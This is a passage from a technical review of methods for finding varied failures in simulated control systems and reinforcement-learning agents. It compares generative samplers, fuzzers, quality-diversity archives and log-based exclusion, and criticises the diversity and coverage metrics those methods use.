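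Restricting the adversary's movements can prevent some unfair collisions. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) do this in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, which applies adaptive stress testing to ships. An adversarial ship may choose a new waypoint only after reaching the last one, and each waypoint must bring it closer to its destination, so it cannot keep turning towards the ship under test. An earlier version used a single adversarial ship and found near-collisions but no collisions. The current version uses several at once.

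## Sampling the whole set of failures: generative models in place of exclusion

Exclusion regions and distance bonuses both depend on a list of known failures, which the tester has to extend after finding each new one. Generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data, could make the list unnecessary. A model that draws at random from all of a system's failures will eventually return every kind, and the tester does not have to choose the radius of an exclusion region or the size of a bonus.

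In the toy system, a perfect sampler would return every failing input with equal probability, so one draw in five would come from the narrow region B. The tester would need five draws on average to find B, compared with 20 random tests, because the sampler never returns a passing input.

### Training a generator without any failures to start from

Peltomäki and Porres set this uniform distribution over counterexamples as the target for their program, WOGAN. It trains a generator, a neural network that turns ten random numbers into a test. A second network, the critic, estimates the average distance the generated tests would have to move to match the training data, called the Wasserstein distance. WOGAN then adjusts the generator to reduce this distance.

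This measure penalises mode collapse. Suppose the training data cover A and B in the right proportions, but the generator produces only inputs in A. A fifth of the probability then has to move from A to B, which are 6 apart, so the distance is 1.2. The distance falls as soon as the generator starts to produce inputs in B.

The training data should consist of failures, but the tester has none at the start, so WOGAN collects data as it trains. On the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, it is allowed 1,500 simulations and uses the first 75 for random tests. It then trains the generator on low-scoring tests and a surrogate on all the tests so far. To choose the next test, WOGAN draws candidates from the generator until the surrogate predicts a robustness value below a threshold for one of them. The threshold starts at zero and rises after each rejection so that the search always ends. About a fifth of the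 later tests are still random, and WOGAN trains both models again after every three tests.

The generator first trains on the lower-scoring half of all tests so far. This share shrinks steadily to a tenth, which shifts the generator's output towards failures. WOGAN also counts every failure as zero, so the search no longer favours A over B for being deeper.

A still has an advantage because it is wider. In the toy system, 75 random tests contain about 15 failures from A and 4 from B, which is enough to learn from. If B were a hundred times narrower, the first 75 tests would have only a 4% chance of hitting it, and all the random tests in the run together would have a 17% chance.

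### How well the generator did

Peltomäki and Porres score a generator on the robustness and diversity of its tests. The quantile scores are the robustness values below which a quarter and three quarters of the tests fall, and lower is better. For the diversity score, they put tests in the same group if no input differs by more than 2.5% of its range, then divide the number of groups by the number of tests. They also count the groups among the failing tests alone. The table compares 1,500 tests from a trained generator with 1,500 random ones, or 300 of each for lane keeping.

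| Requirement | Samples with a failure, random | Samples with a failure, WOGAN | Groups of failures, random | Groups of failures, WOGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds | 98% | 100% | 4.2 | 451.4 |
| The same, but speed stays below 50 for the first 8 seconds | 74% | 100% | 1.2 | 135.1 |
| Car stays in its lane on a road with nine curvature settings | 100% | 100% | 7.0 | 14.3 |
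| Fuel mixture stays close to its target after a sudden throttle change | 90% | 42% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| F-16 stays above the ground | 6% | 0% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Speed stays below 120 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

WOGAN had already used a full budget of simulations for training, so a fair comparison would double the figures in the random column. Doubling them makes little difference in the first two rows, but it removes most or all of WOGAN's advantage in lane keeping.

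The surrogate caused the poor result for the fuel mixture because it was inaccurate near zero and rejected many real failures. Without the surrogate as a filter, the generator found a failure in 96% of samples. WOGAN found no failures of the speed limit requirement, although most of the tools in the 2023 competition did. A generator can therefore learn to produce samples with low scores without producing a failure.

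### Why nobody can check that the target was reached

One simulation is enough to confirm a counterexample, but checking that a generator samples uniformly from all counterexamples requires knowing where they all are. In the toy system, a generator that returns only inputs in A has perfect quantile scores, since every test fails. Its diversity score is somewhat lower than if it also returned inputs in B, but the tester does not know what the score should be. Even a perfect generator has a lower diversity score than random testing if the failures fill only a small part of the input space.

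With many inputs, a high diversity score is also too easy to get. Each transmission test consists of six throttle and six brake values, and two tests rarely agree on all twelve. WOGAN scored 1.000 on most of the transmission requirements, the same as random testing. A generator that used only a fifth of each input's range, about four billionths of the input space, would still score 1.000. The 451 groups in the table therefore show that the failing inputs are not near-copies, but those inputs could all come from one failure region.

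WOGAN also assumes that the system is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result. Otherwise "the set of failing inputs" has no clear meaning, and one chance result can put a harmless test into the training data. The method needs a robustness value that changes gradually. Peltomäki and Porres left out a benchmark whose robustness takes only a few values, because the generator may never improve on such a benchmark.

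### Weighting failures by how likely they are

A uniform sampler treats all failing inputs alike, even if some would hardly ever occur in use. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, weight each failure by its probability:

$$p^\star(x)\;\propto\;\mathbb{1}[\rho(x)\le 0]\;p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of a disturbance $x$, such as a sequence of sensor errors, and the bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Adaptive stress testing looks for the peak of this distribution, while their method, DiFS, tries to sample all of it. In the toy system, if inputs near 8 were ten times as likely as inputs near 2, B would supply 71% of the draws even though it is narrower.

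DiFS uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. The network also receives a desired robustness value, so it can learn from near misses how to generate disturbances with lower values. Training starts with 10,000 random disturbances and a threshold at their median robustness value. In each round, the network generates 10,000 disturbances with desired values between the threshold and failure, and the simulator runs them. The threshold then moves to the median of the new results, and the network trains on the low-scoring runs from all rounds. Training stops when the threshold reaches the failure level, meaning at least half of the new runs fail. For the F-16, the threshold is the 30th percentile instead of the median.

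Delecki and colleagues measured the share of real failures that a generator reaches, which WOGAN's scores cannot measure. They ran random simulations of each system until they had 1,000 failures, then drew a neighbourhood around each failure, extending to the fifth-nearest other failure. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure. They compared DiFS with adaptive stress testing and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits two bell curves to the lowest-scoring runs. All three methods had the same number of simulations. The table gives coverage, with the share of generated runs that failed in brackets.

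| System | DiFS | Cross-entropy method | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum that must stay upright | 0.90 (80%) | 0.47 (60%) | 0.12 (34%) |
| Car at a crossroads | 0.88 (57%) | 0.06 (88%) | 0.05 (85%) |
| Lunar lander | 0.88 (67%) | no failures | 0.03 (91%) |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.98 (69%) | 0.34 (42%) | 0.00 (41%) |

At the crossroads, the two methods with the highest failure rates covered almost none of the real failures. The pendulum can fall to either side. The cross-entropy method covered just under half of its failures, with hardly any variation between runs, possibly because it found falls to only one side each time.

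Coverage can be high even when a failure mode is missing, because each mode counts only in proportion to its share of the failures. In the toy system, a sampler that returns only A would have a coverage of about 0.80, or 0.998 if B were a hundred times narrower. The later version of the paper, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, found more than one group of disturbances in only two of these four systems, the pendulum and the lander. The pendulum's two groups are steady pushes in opposite directions, which should be about equally common. These tests therefore do not show whether DiFS would find a rare mode alongside a dominant one.

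Measuring coverage also takes a lot of computation. For the lander, it took 2 billion random simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. Anyone who can run that many simulations already has a large random sample of failures and hardly needs the generator.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied the method to a crossroads where the starting positions and speeds vary. They trained one model for each direction from which the other car can arrive. Coverage ranged from 0.43 to 0.90 and the share of generated runs that failed ranged from 0.5% to 21%, with the highest coverage where the failure rate was lowest. Wang and colleagues say that the two sometimes trade off, because a model that generates many kinds of failure also generates more safe runs.

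The other car's behaviour is partly random in this simulation, so the same sensor errors can cause a collision in one run and not in the next. The target distribution therefore weights each sequence of errors by its probability of causing a collision. A single run gives only a rough indication of that probability.

### A commercial truck planner

These test systems were all fairly simple. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried DiFS and adaptive stress testing on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort the position the truck perceives. The typical error grows with distance, reaching about 2 metres lengthwise at 50 metres. They chose this error level as an upper limit for an acceptable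 sensor rather than measuring it on a real one.

A simple driver model collided in 40.1% of random simulations, but the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. DiFS produced nine in 300 runs, but its sensor errors were much more probable. Warner and colleagues attribute five of the nine collisions to the planner and four to situations in which the truck could no longer have braked in time. DiFS had only 1,000 training runs, compared with 100,000 for the lander and the F-16, so too little training may partly explain the low collision rate.

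Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which describes many sequences as combinations of a few basic ones, to 300 failures from adaptive stress testing. They grouped the resulting components into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of sensor errors. They call these sequences "eigenfailures", and all of them caused collisions when replayed in the same and similar scenarios. Errors along the road mattered more and varied more than errors across it, and the first three components explained only 40% of the variation in errors along the road. A collision required the perceived position to shift to the left, but the sequences also contained earlier shifts to the right that served no purpose. Warner and colleagues attribute these earlier shifts to the way the learner optimizes for reward.

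The three clusters may be variants of one failure, because they come from a method that Warner and colleagues themselves describe as prone to mode collapse. Their number therefore doesn't show how many failure modes the planner has. The nine collisions from DiFS would be a better sample but are too few to group. Warner and colleagues call DiFS's failures more diverse but give no measure of diversity. They leave preventing mode collapse to future work, and mention changing the scale of the sensor errors during training as one idea.

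### Choosing real tests with the help of a cheap simulator

Thousands of training runs are impossible if each test uses a real robot. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a cheap system, such as a simulator, to choose a few tests for an expensive one. The method picks scenarios from a pool instead of generating new ones, but it also aims to cover many kinds of failure.

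It estimates how badly the expensive system will do in a scenario by combining a surrogate, trained on the few real results, with cheap results for similar scenarios:

$$\mu = \bar y_r + \beta\,(\bar y_s' - \bar y_s)$$

Higher values mean worse behaviour. The term $\bar y_r$ is the surrogate's average prediction for a small set of similar scenarios, $\bar y_s$ is the cheap system's average on the same set, and $\bar y_s'$ is the cheap system's average on a larger set. If these are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.7 because the small set was milder than usual. The method calculates $\beta$ from the correlation between the two systems, so a cheap system that is uncorrelated with the other has no effect on the estimate.

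Before using this estimate, the method selects scenarios that differ from those already tested. It groups the tested scenarios and gives each candidate a novelty score based on mutual information, which is meant to be high for candidates that lie between groups or far from all of them. It then keeps the novel candidates with a high estimated severity, divides them into clusters and tests one from each.

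The novelty score does not quite work as Parashar and colleagues intend. It measures uncertainty about which group a candidate belongs to, so a candidate very far from every group scores low because it certainly belongs to none. If all tests of the toy system so far lay close to 2, a candidate at 8 would score almost zero, while one slightly outside the tested range would score well. The search would then expand outwards step by step. In their driving experiment, the score still picked out unexplored scenarios, perhaps because no candidate was that far from the rest.

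On a real four-legged robot, the method found severe errors in following speed commands in 20% of its tests, while a competing method found none. Each method had 30 tests, and the experiment had only two repetitions. Another experiment looked for missed vehicles in road images, using synthetic copies of the images as the system that was easier to test. The full method found failures in 24% of its tests, with a coverage score of 0.78. Without the novelty score and the clustering, the share of failures rose to 32%, but coverage fell to 0.48. Coverage here is based on the average distance between failures, so two tight groups far apart can also score high.

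The system that takes less compute to run helped much less in a driving benchmark where the correlation between the two systems was only about 0.15. Ignoring that system gave slightly more failures (35% of tests instead of 32%) and slightly lower coverage.

### When a dominant failure mode crowds out the rest

Sampling works best when the failure modes are of similar size and the tester can run many simulations. It then provides many examples of each mode for checking a repair, and it can capture failure regions of any shape without needing a set radius or box. A likelihood-weighted sampler also indicates which failures are most likely in use, if the probability model is realistic.

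Exclusion works better than sampling when one mode accounts for nearly all failures. If B in the toy system were a hundred times narrower, a perfect uniform sampler of failures would return one from B only once in 401 draws on average. It would save the tester from running passing tests, but not from drawing repeated failures from A. Once the tester has excluded A, every further failure comes from B.

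A tester needs 299 failures from a perfect sampler to have a 95% chance of seeing a mode that makes up 1% of failures. At DiFS's failure rate on the truck planner, a realistic system, collecting that many would take about 10,000 simulations, or more than five days at the speed of that experiment.

A real sampler may also never learn the rare mode. Late in WOGAN's training, the data come from the lowest-scoring tenth of the tests. If more than a tenth of all tests come from A, near misses around an undiscovered B no longer enter the data. FlexiFal's decision trees similarly ignore near misses once a tree has a failing leaf. DiFS has a similar weakness because its threshold falls whenever enough new runs score lower, even if they all lie in the same region.

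Combining a generative model with exclusion could help. A trained WOGAN generator takes about 3 milliseconds to produce a transmission test, and simulating the test takes about 300. The tester could therefore save time by discarding every draw in a known failure region before simulating it. In the toy system with the narrow B, a perfect sampler would produce 401 draws in about a second, and the tester would simulate only one of them. If the generator has never learned B, the tester would also have to remove the known failures from its training data, so that it trains on near misses elsewhere instead. None of these studies tried either step.

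## Counting distinct failures: reinforcement learning agents under six testing methods

Methods for finding varied failures are hard to compare because researchers usually test their own method on systems they chose, with their own measure of variety. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran six methods on the same three agents, which are controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Five of the methods are fuzzers, programs that test software with many generated inputs, and the sixth is random testing.

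### Three agents, twelve hours per run

The first agent, in MountainCar, drives a car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The agent fails if the car does not reach the top within 200 steps. The second, in BipedalWalker, controls a two-legged robot crossing rough ground whose shape depends on 15 numbers, and it fails if the robot falls within 300 steps. The third drives a car in CARLA, a detailed traffic simulator. Each test uses 66 numbers to set the route, the weather and the other vehicles, and the agent fails if it has a collision or does not arrive within 200 steps. Kang and colleagues chose agents that seldom fail. In 1,000 random tests each, the agents failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time.

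MDPFuzz mutates earlier tests and uses the rewards they earned to choose which to mutate next. CureFuzz prioritises tests that lead to unfamiliar states, measured by how badly a neural network predicts them. G-Model is a diffusion model that learns what normal tests look like and generates unusual ones. SeqDivFuzz compares each run with earlier ones while it is still going and stops it if it looks too similar to any of them, which amounts to excluding known behaviour. QDFuzz keeps an archive of different behaviours.

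Each method had 12 hours per agent, and Kang and colleagues repeated every experiment five times. They counted two failures as different if the starting configuration or the resulting run differed. This rule counts near-copies as different, so they also grouped the failures by similarity of input and, separately, by similarity of run.

| Method | BipedalWalker: failures | Input groups | Behaviour groups | CARLA: failures | Input groups | Behaviour groups |
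|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 77 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The number of groups comes from the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well separated a set of groups is. The coefficient is undefined for a single group, so 2 is probably the lowest possible score. A score of 2.0 may therefore mean the failures did not fall into groups.

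### More failures or more kinds of failure

MDPFuzz found the most failures in each of the three agents. Random testing came second on BipedalWalker and on MountainCar, where it found 5,731 failures to MDPFuzz's 5,861. Random testing did well because it spends no time choosing tests. On BipedalWalker it ran about 445,000 tests in 12 hours, while SeqDivFuzz, which spends most of its time comparing runs, ran about 7,400. QDFuzz had the highest share of failing tests on BipedalWalker (5.6%, compared with 1.8% for random testing), so it might have found the most failures there if each simulation had been much slower.

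Simulations in CARLA are slow, and each method ran only about 2,000 tests there. Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance matters more in complex tasks like this one, and point out that QDFuzz overtook random testing. But the number of failures QDFuzz found varied by 68% between runs, so its lead of 195 to 157 could easily be due to chance. MDPFuzz had a larger lead, but its results also varied a lot, by 55%.

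They also describe a trade-off between the number of failures and their variety. The table supports this for CARLA, where MDPFuzz found the most failures and had the lowest behaviour score. But on BipedalWalker, the three methods that found the most failures also found the most behaviour groups. The methods that scored 2.0 there found at most about 1,000 failures, which may have been too few to reveal rare groups.

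Varied inputs did not reliably produce varied behaviour. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz had the highest score for input variety but the lowest possible score for behaviour variety. On MountainCar, every method scored 2.0 for behaviour variety, so this measure could not distinguish between them. Across the three agents together, none of the differences in input variety was statistically significant.

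To check whether the groups reflect causes, Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker failures. The walker fell forwards after losing its footing at low speed in the two failures from one group, and fell backwards in the two from another. This is encouraging, but four examples cannot establish that 16 groups have 16 different causes, and the direction of a fall describes the failure more than it explains it.

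### Failures that another agent avoids

If no agent could pass a test, failing it does not show a fault in the agent under test. Each CARLA test is defined by 66 numbers, too many for Kang and colleagues to check by hand whether the test was passable. They therefore gave every test that the agent failed to a second, independently trained agent and kept the failure only if the second agent passed. On random tests, the second agents for MountainCar and BipedalWalker never failed, and the one for CARLA failed 2.5% of the time.

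This check excludes unfair tests, but it can also exclude fair ones. If both agents fail a test because they share a weakness, the test looks impossible and the tester discards a real fault. The check can also accept an unfair comparison in CARLA, where the verdict sometimes changes between identical runs, so the second agent may have passed by luck.

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines faults by comparison with a second agent, a "challenger" trained on recorded runs of the agent under test. It reports a fault wherever the challenger earns even slightly more reward, so a fault may be no worse than a slow route to the goal. The count also depends heavily on the challenger. On the paper's version of MountainCar, three ways of training it led to averages of 1,243, 2,144 and 3,752 faults.

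### An archive with one worst case per cell

QDFuzz is based on quality diversity, a family of evolutionary methods that look for many good solutions that differ from each other. The most widely used of these methods, MAP-Elites, divides a space of behaviours into a grid of cells. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how it first fills some cells with random solutions. It then repeatedly picks a solution from the archive, which is the set of solutions stored in the grid, changes it slightly, runs it and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. The new solution enters the archive if that cell is empty or if it performs better than the solution already there, a rule *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) also describes.

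Roboticists normally use the method to find good controllers. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to testing. The controller stays the same, each solution is a test, and a test beats another if the agent earns less reward in it. For each cell $b$, the search looks for

$$x_b^\star=\arg\min_{x\,:\,b(x)=b} R(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is the total reward in test $x$ and $b(x)$ is the cell that the agent's behaviour falls into. The reward plays the part of the robustness value.

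A filled cell acts as a soft exclusion region. Suppose the grid for the toy system divides the inputs into ten cells of width 1, using the input as the measure of behaviour. Once the archive holds $x=2$, with a robustness value of −1, no other test can replace it. The failure at $x=8$ has a value of only −0.25, but it still enters the archive because it is compared only with tests in its own cell. The tester does not have to choose a radius after each failure or keep a separate list.

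The exclusion is soft because the search may still run tests whose cell already holds a worse failure. The archive can also lose a discovery, because when two faults lead to behaviour in the same cell, it keeps only the test with the lower reward.

Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with novelty search, MDPFuzz and random testing. They gave each method 5,000 tests per agent, used a grid of 50 by 50 cells and repeated the experiments ten times. MAP-Elites found 206% more failures than random testing in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. It found 30% more in BipedalWalker and 12% more in Taxi, where the agent picks up and drops off a passenger. Novelty search, which ignores the reward, found 56% more failures than random testing in BipedalWalker but 23% fewer in Taxi.

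The variety of failures increased substantially only in Lunar Lander, where MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing did. In the other two environments, the methods filled nearly the same number of cells with failures, so the extra failures mostly repeated behaviour that random testing had also found.

These experiments fixed all random events in the simulator, so each test always produced the same reward and behaviour. Otherwise, one unlucky run could give a harmless test a very low reward and put it in the archive, where real failures in the same cell might never replace it.

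### The description decides what counts as distinct

*Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes choosing the axes of the grid as a job for expert users. For Lunar Lander, Mazouni and colleagues used the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. On these axes, MAP-Elites found far more varied failures than random testing. When they instead compared the final states of the failing runs, the failures from the quality diversity methods were up to 30% less spread out.

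Their explanation is that the spacecraft first touches down in many different places, then slides towards the landing pad and hits the same edge of the landscape. An engineer would count many failures here if the goal is to learn how the agent lands, but might count only one if the goal is to learn what it hits.

They also tried four pairs of axes for BipedalWalker, such as the robot's average distance from the goal and the angle of its body. MAP-Elites found at least 11.5% more failures than random testing with every pair. Novelty search found from 20% fewer to 90% more, depending on the pair, because only the axes guide its search.

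The number of failing cells also depends on cell size. The toy system has two failure regions, but with cells of width 1 it has four failing cells, because each region crosses a boundary between cells. It has six with cells of width 0.5 and two with cells of width 5.

He et al. counted "distinct bugs" by dividing the starting states into cells, and their results fell at both extremes. In MountainCar, the 3,752 faults fell into about 58 cells, which may be neighbours along a single stretch of starting positions. In Hopper, a one-legged robot with many more starting values, 1,739 faults occupied 1,649 cells, so nearly every fault counted as distinct.

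Grouping the faults by behaviour did not always give a stable count of distinct failures. He and colleagues repeatedly merged the most similar runs and stopped at a chosen distance, expressed as a fraction of the largest distance at which any groups merged. For Hopper, they got 1,030 patterns at a fraction of 0.1, 94 at 0.2 and 57 at 0.3. For MountainCar, they got three or four at every setting. A tester can repeat the count at several settings, and should trust a number of failure modes only if it barely changes. The same problem comes up when comparing a new failure with a log of old ones.

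### Spreading the tests instead of the failures

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) presents PRT, a method that places each new test far from all earlier ones, whether those passed or failed. It uses no description of behaviour. Finding the emptiest spot exactly is very hard with many inputs, so PRT sets one input at a time. It finds the largest gap between the earlier tests' values for that input and picks a value there. It then sets the next input using only the earlier tests near that value.

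If the existing values are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, PRT tests the boundary at 1 before 0.5, the middle of the largest gap, because 1 is 0.3 from the nearest value and 0.5 is only 0.2 away. Testing boundaries early is useful because the hardest tasks are often there, for instance those with the highest starting speeds. If the tester expects the hardest tasks elsewhere, PRT can shift its early tests. In Mountain Car, the hardest start should be near the bottom of the valley with no speed, so Lin and colleagues moved the boundary tests to the middle.

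In the toy system, a simplified PRT starts at 5 and then always tests the point farthest from its earlier tests, so it tries 0 and 10, then 2.5 and 7.5, and so on. It reaches the narrow failure region B within 17 tests, while random sampling takes 20 on average.

Lin and colleagues used agents that fail between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, much less often than Kang and colleagues' agents. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure.

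| Agent | PRT | Random testing | Quality diversity | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 63 | 492 | 1,617 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 567 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 656 | 96 |
| Humanoid (walking robot, 47 inputs) | 525 | 1,261 | 1,789 | 1,268 |

Random testing beat both guided methods in Cart Pole because every passing test there earns the same reward, which gives them no guidance towards failures. In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the failures and lead MDPFuzz to them. The failures there begin slightly further up the slope than Lin and colleagues guessed. A simple task therefore does not guarantee that random testing will do well, since it also matters how rare the failures are and whether the reward guides the search towards them.

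Quality diversity missed a whole area of failures in Cart Pole, where the cart starts at the left end of the track with almost no speed. Lin and colleagues report that after finding a failure, the method concentrated on mutating it, and they expect that more tests would hardly have helped. The archive should prevent this repetition. However, they had to adapt its settings from another task for three of the four agents, so a better behaviour description might have reduced the repetition.

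PRT also had the highest diversity score for all four agents. That score measures how evenly all tests are spread, including those that pass, so a method could score well without finding any failures. PRT keeps moving away from every earlier test, so it can reach isolated failures far from the expected ones even though it does not exclude known failures.

### What repairs reveal about causes

A diversity score measures differences in inputs or runs. Repair tests causes more directly, because a change that removes one failure should also remove others with the same cause.

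Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent six times, each time on the failures from one method, and then ran all six methods on each retrained agent. After the agent was retrained on QDFuzz's failures, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer failures in it. No other method's count fell as much when the agent had been retrained on that method's failures. Kang and colleagues suggest that QDFuzz's varied failures gave the agent more to learn from.

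The other results point to a different explanation. Training on failures from random testing reduced QDFuzz's count by 51%, and training on those from SeqDivFuzz reduced it by almost 80%. QDFuzz's count therefore fell sharply after most repairs, and its own failures were among the less effective ones to train on. After the agent was trained on QDFuzz's failures, random testing found 15% more failures than before, SeqDivFuzz 22% more and MDPFuzz 31% more.

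Only SeqDivFuzz's failures improved the agent against all six methods, by between 2.0% and 79.5%. SeqDivFuzz had found fewer than a hundred failures and had the lowest possible behaviour score, while QDFuzz had the highest behaviour score. For this agent at least, the behaviour score did not predict which failures would lead to a broad repair. SeqDivFuzz had the highest input score, but that score varied widely between runs, and one agent is too few to establish a link between input score and broad repair.

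Retraining is an imprecise way to test for shared causes, because it can change the agent's behaviour everywhere. Kang and colleagues reran the 1,000 random tests from the start of the study, of which the original agent had failed 16. After training on the failures QDFuzz found, the agent failed 19, including about 15 that it had previously passed. Retraining had removed most of the old failures but created about as many new ones, which a tester who reran only the old failures would have missed.

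He and colleagues had better results when they retrained agents on runs in which the challenger had done better. In MountainCar, all of the roughly 167 known failures disappeared, but a new two-hour search with CureFuzz found 37 others. For Walker2D, a two-legged robot, the known failures fell from 252 to 6, and the new search found 105 others. The counts alone don't show whether the new failures have the old cause at different inputs, a cause the earlier search missed, or a cause the retraining introduced.

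### Many bad scenarios, few flaws

A repair that changes only a few decisions gives clearer evidence. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, studied three controllers that had also learned from rewards. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage sets how fast a computer sends data, and Park assigns jobs to servers. Their search looks for network conditions $e$ with high regret:

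$$\text{regret}(e) = J(\text{best reference};\,e) - J(\text{controller};\,e)$$

$J$ is the total reward, and the references are mostly established hand-written methods. Regret is a graded version of the check with a second agent. If the network is so bad that no method works, the references also do badly and regret stays low.

The worst scenarios for each controller came from a few recurring mistakes, so counting scenarios would have greatly overestimated the number of flaws. Park sent small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. In the scenarios the search found, 76% of jobs went to one slow server, compared with 6% under normal workloads, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of the decisions. Sage cut its sending rate when the available bandwidth dropped and then raised it far too slowly. After one sharp drop, it took 9.15 seconds to recover half of its previous sending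 window, while BBR, one of the references, took 0.05 seconds.

However, the search method helps to explain why it found so few flaws. The search earns the same high score each time it exposes the same weakness, as Hè and colleagues acknowledge, so the scoring rewards finding that weakness again. The results show that many scenarios can share a flaw, but they do not show that the controllers have only a few flaws.

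Hè and colleagues then derived simple rules from the scenarios, for example that Park should use a fast server when a small job arrives and the slow server is backed up. The rules correct the controller only in situations they cover. If rules from one set of scenarios also fix scenarios from another search tool, the two sets probably share a flaw. For Sage, the rules removed 90% and 98.5% of the performance gap in scenarios from two other tools. For Pensieve, they removed only 22% of the gap in scenarios from the tool Indago, so those scenarios may involve different flaws, or the same flaw in situations the rules do not cover.

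With the rules in place, Hè and colleagues searched again, because the worst flaws can hide less severe ones. Sage's average performance gap in the scenarios found fell from 64% in the first search to 15% in the second, after one set of rules, and to just under 4% in the third and fourth. Park's gap fell from 33% to 6%, then to 3% and 2%. The later searches could find milder problems because the rules had made the original ones less rewarding to find.

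## Excluding failures from an old log: parking, humanoid and driving agents

A reinforcement learning agent fails often while it is still learning, and the training program usually records every attempt in a log. Testers therefore have a list of failures before they run any tests. In *DreamTest*, Xu and colleagues count a test as a novel failure if the trained agent fails it and its environment configuration (the chosen settings of the test) matches no failing configuration in the log. Two configurations match if all their numbers are equal after rounding to four decimal places.

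They applied this rule to three agents. The parking agent has to steer a car into a given slot, and 24 numbers describe the slot, the car's starting position and heading, and the parked cars. The humanoid agent has to keep a two-legged robot upright for 300 steps from a starting pose described by 47 numbers. The DonkeyCar agent uses camera images to drive along a road built from twelve elements.

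### Starting from old failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a failure predictor on results from earlier versions of an agent, which failed more often, because a good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples. Their typical humanoid agent failed once in about 110,000 random attempts. When they used the predictor to choose starting poses, a typical search for a failure took 33 attempts.

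They also tried rerunning the logged failures, most recent first, which typically took about 10,000 attempts. One of their five humanoid agents passed every configuration it had failed in training but still failed on others, so agents can learn to handle particular cases without losing the underlying weakness.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, combined the two ideas in a tool called Indago. It trains a classifier on the logged configurations and their results, then searches for configurations that the classifier predicts will fail. In its most effective settings, the search starts from logged failures, excluding those from the first 30% of training. Biagiola and Tonella knew that the agent might have adapted to these old cases, but expected that a suitable change to a case could make the agent fail again. For example, the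 agent might now manage a parking task it once failed, but fail if the car starts out facing the other way.

A search that starts from logged failures can return one of them unchanged. Indago's hill climber, which repeatedly moves to the best nearby configuration, keeps the original among the candidates and returns it if no change scores higher. Its genetic algorithm also keeps high-scoring parents, and it replaces weak candidates with more logged failures. If the agent still fails on an unchanged configuration, the failure count rises even though the search has found no new failure.

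Rerunning old failures can produce more failures than searching for new ones. In Biagiola and Tonella's experiments, rerunning produced an average of 31 failures on Parking, compared with 13 for hill climbing and 27 for the genetic algorithm. On the driving agent, it produced 13, compared with 11 for hill climbing and 42 for the genetic algorithm. The raw counts do not show how many of those 42 were also old.

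In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) extended Indago with a reward for distance between tests, and counted groups of similar behaviour as well as failures. On Parking, their version found fewer failures than Indago (10 versus 14.5) but more groups (7 versus 5). Grouping reduces repetition within the results, but a group can still consist entirely of replayed failures from the log.

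### Labels that go out of date

To check the log, Xu and colleagues reran most of its configurations with the final agent. The result changed for 2.0% of configurations in Parking, 7.9% in Humanoid and 10.0% in DonkeyCar. These percentages are small because most configurations passed both times. The failure rates before and after the rerun imply that the result changed for a much larger share of the failures.

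| Agent | Configurations rerun | Logged failures | Logged failures that now pass | Failures in the rerun | Failures in the rerun that the log lists as passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | about 117 | 71 (61%) | about 66 | 20 (30%) |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | about 740 | 439 (59%) | about 710 | 406 (57%) |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | about 590 | 227 (38%) | about 660 | 291 (44%) |

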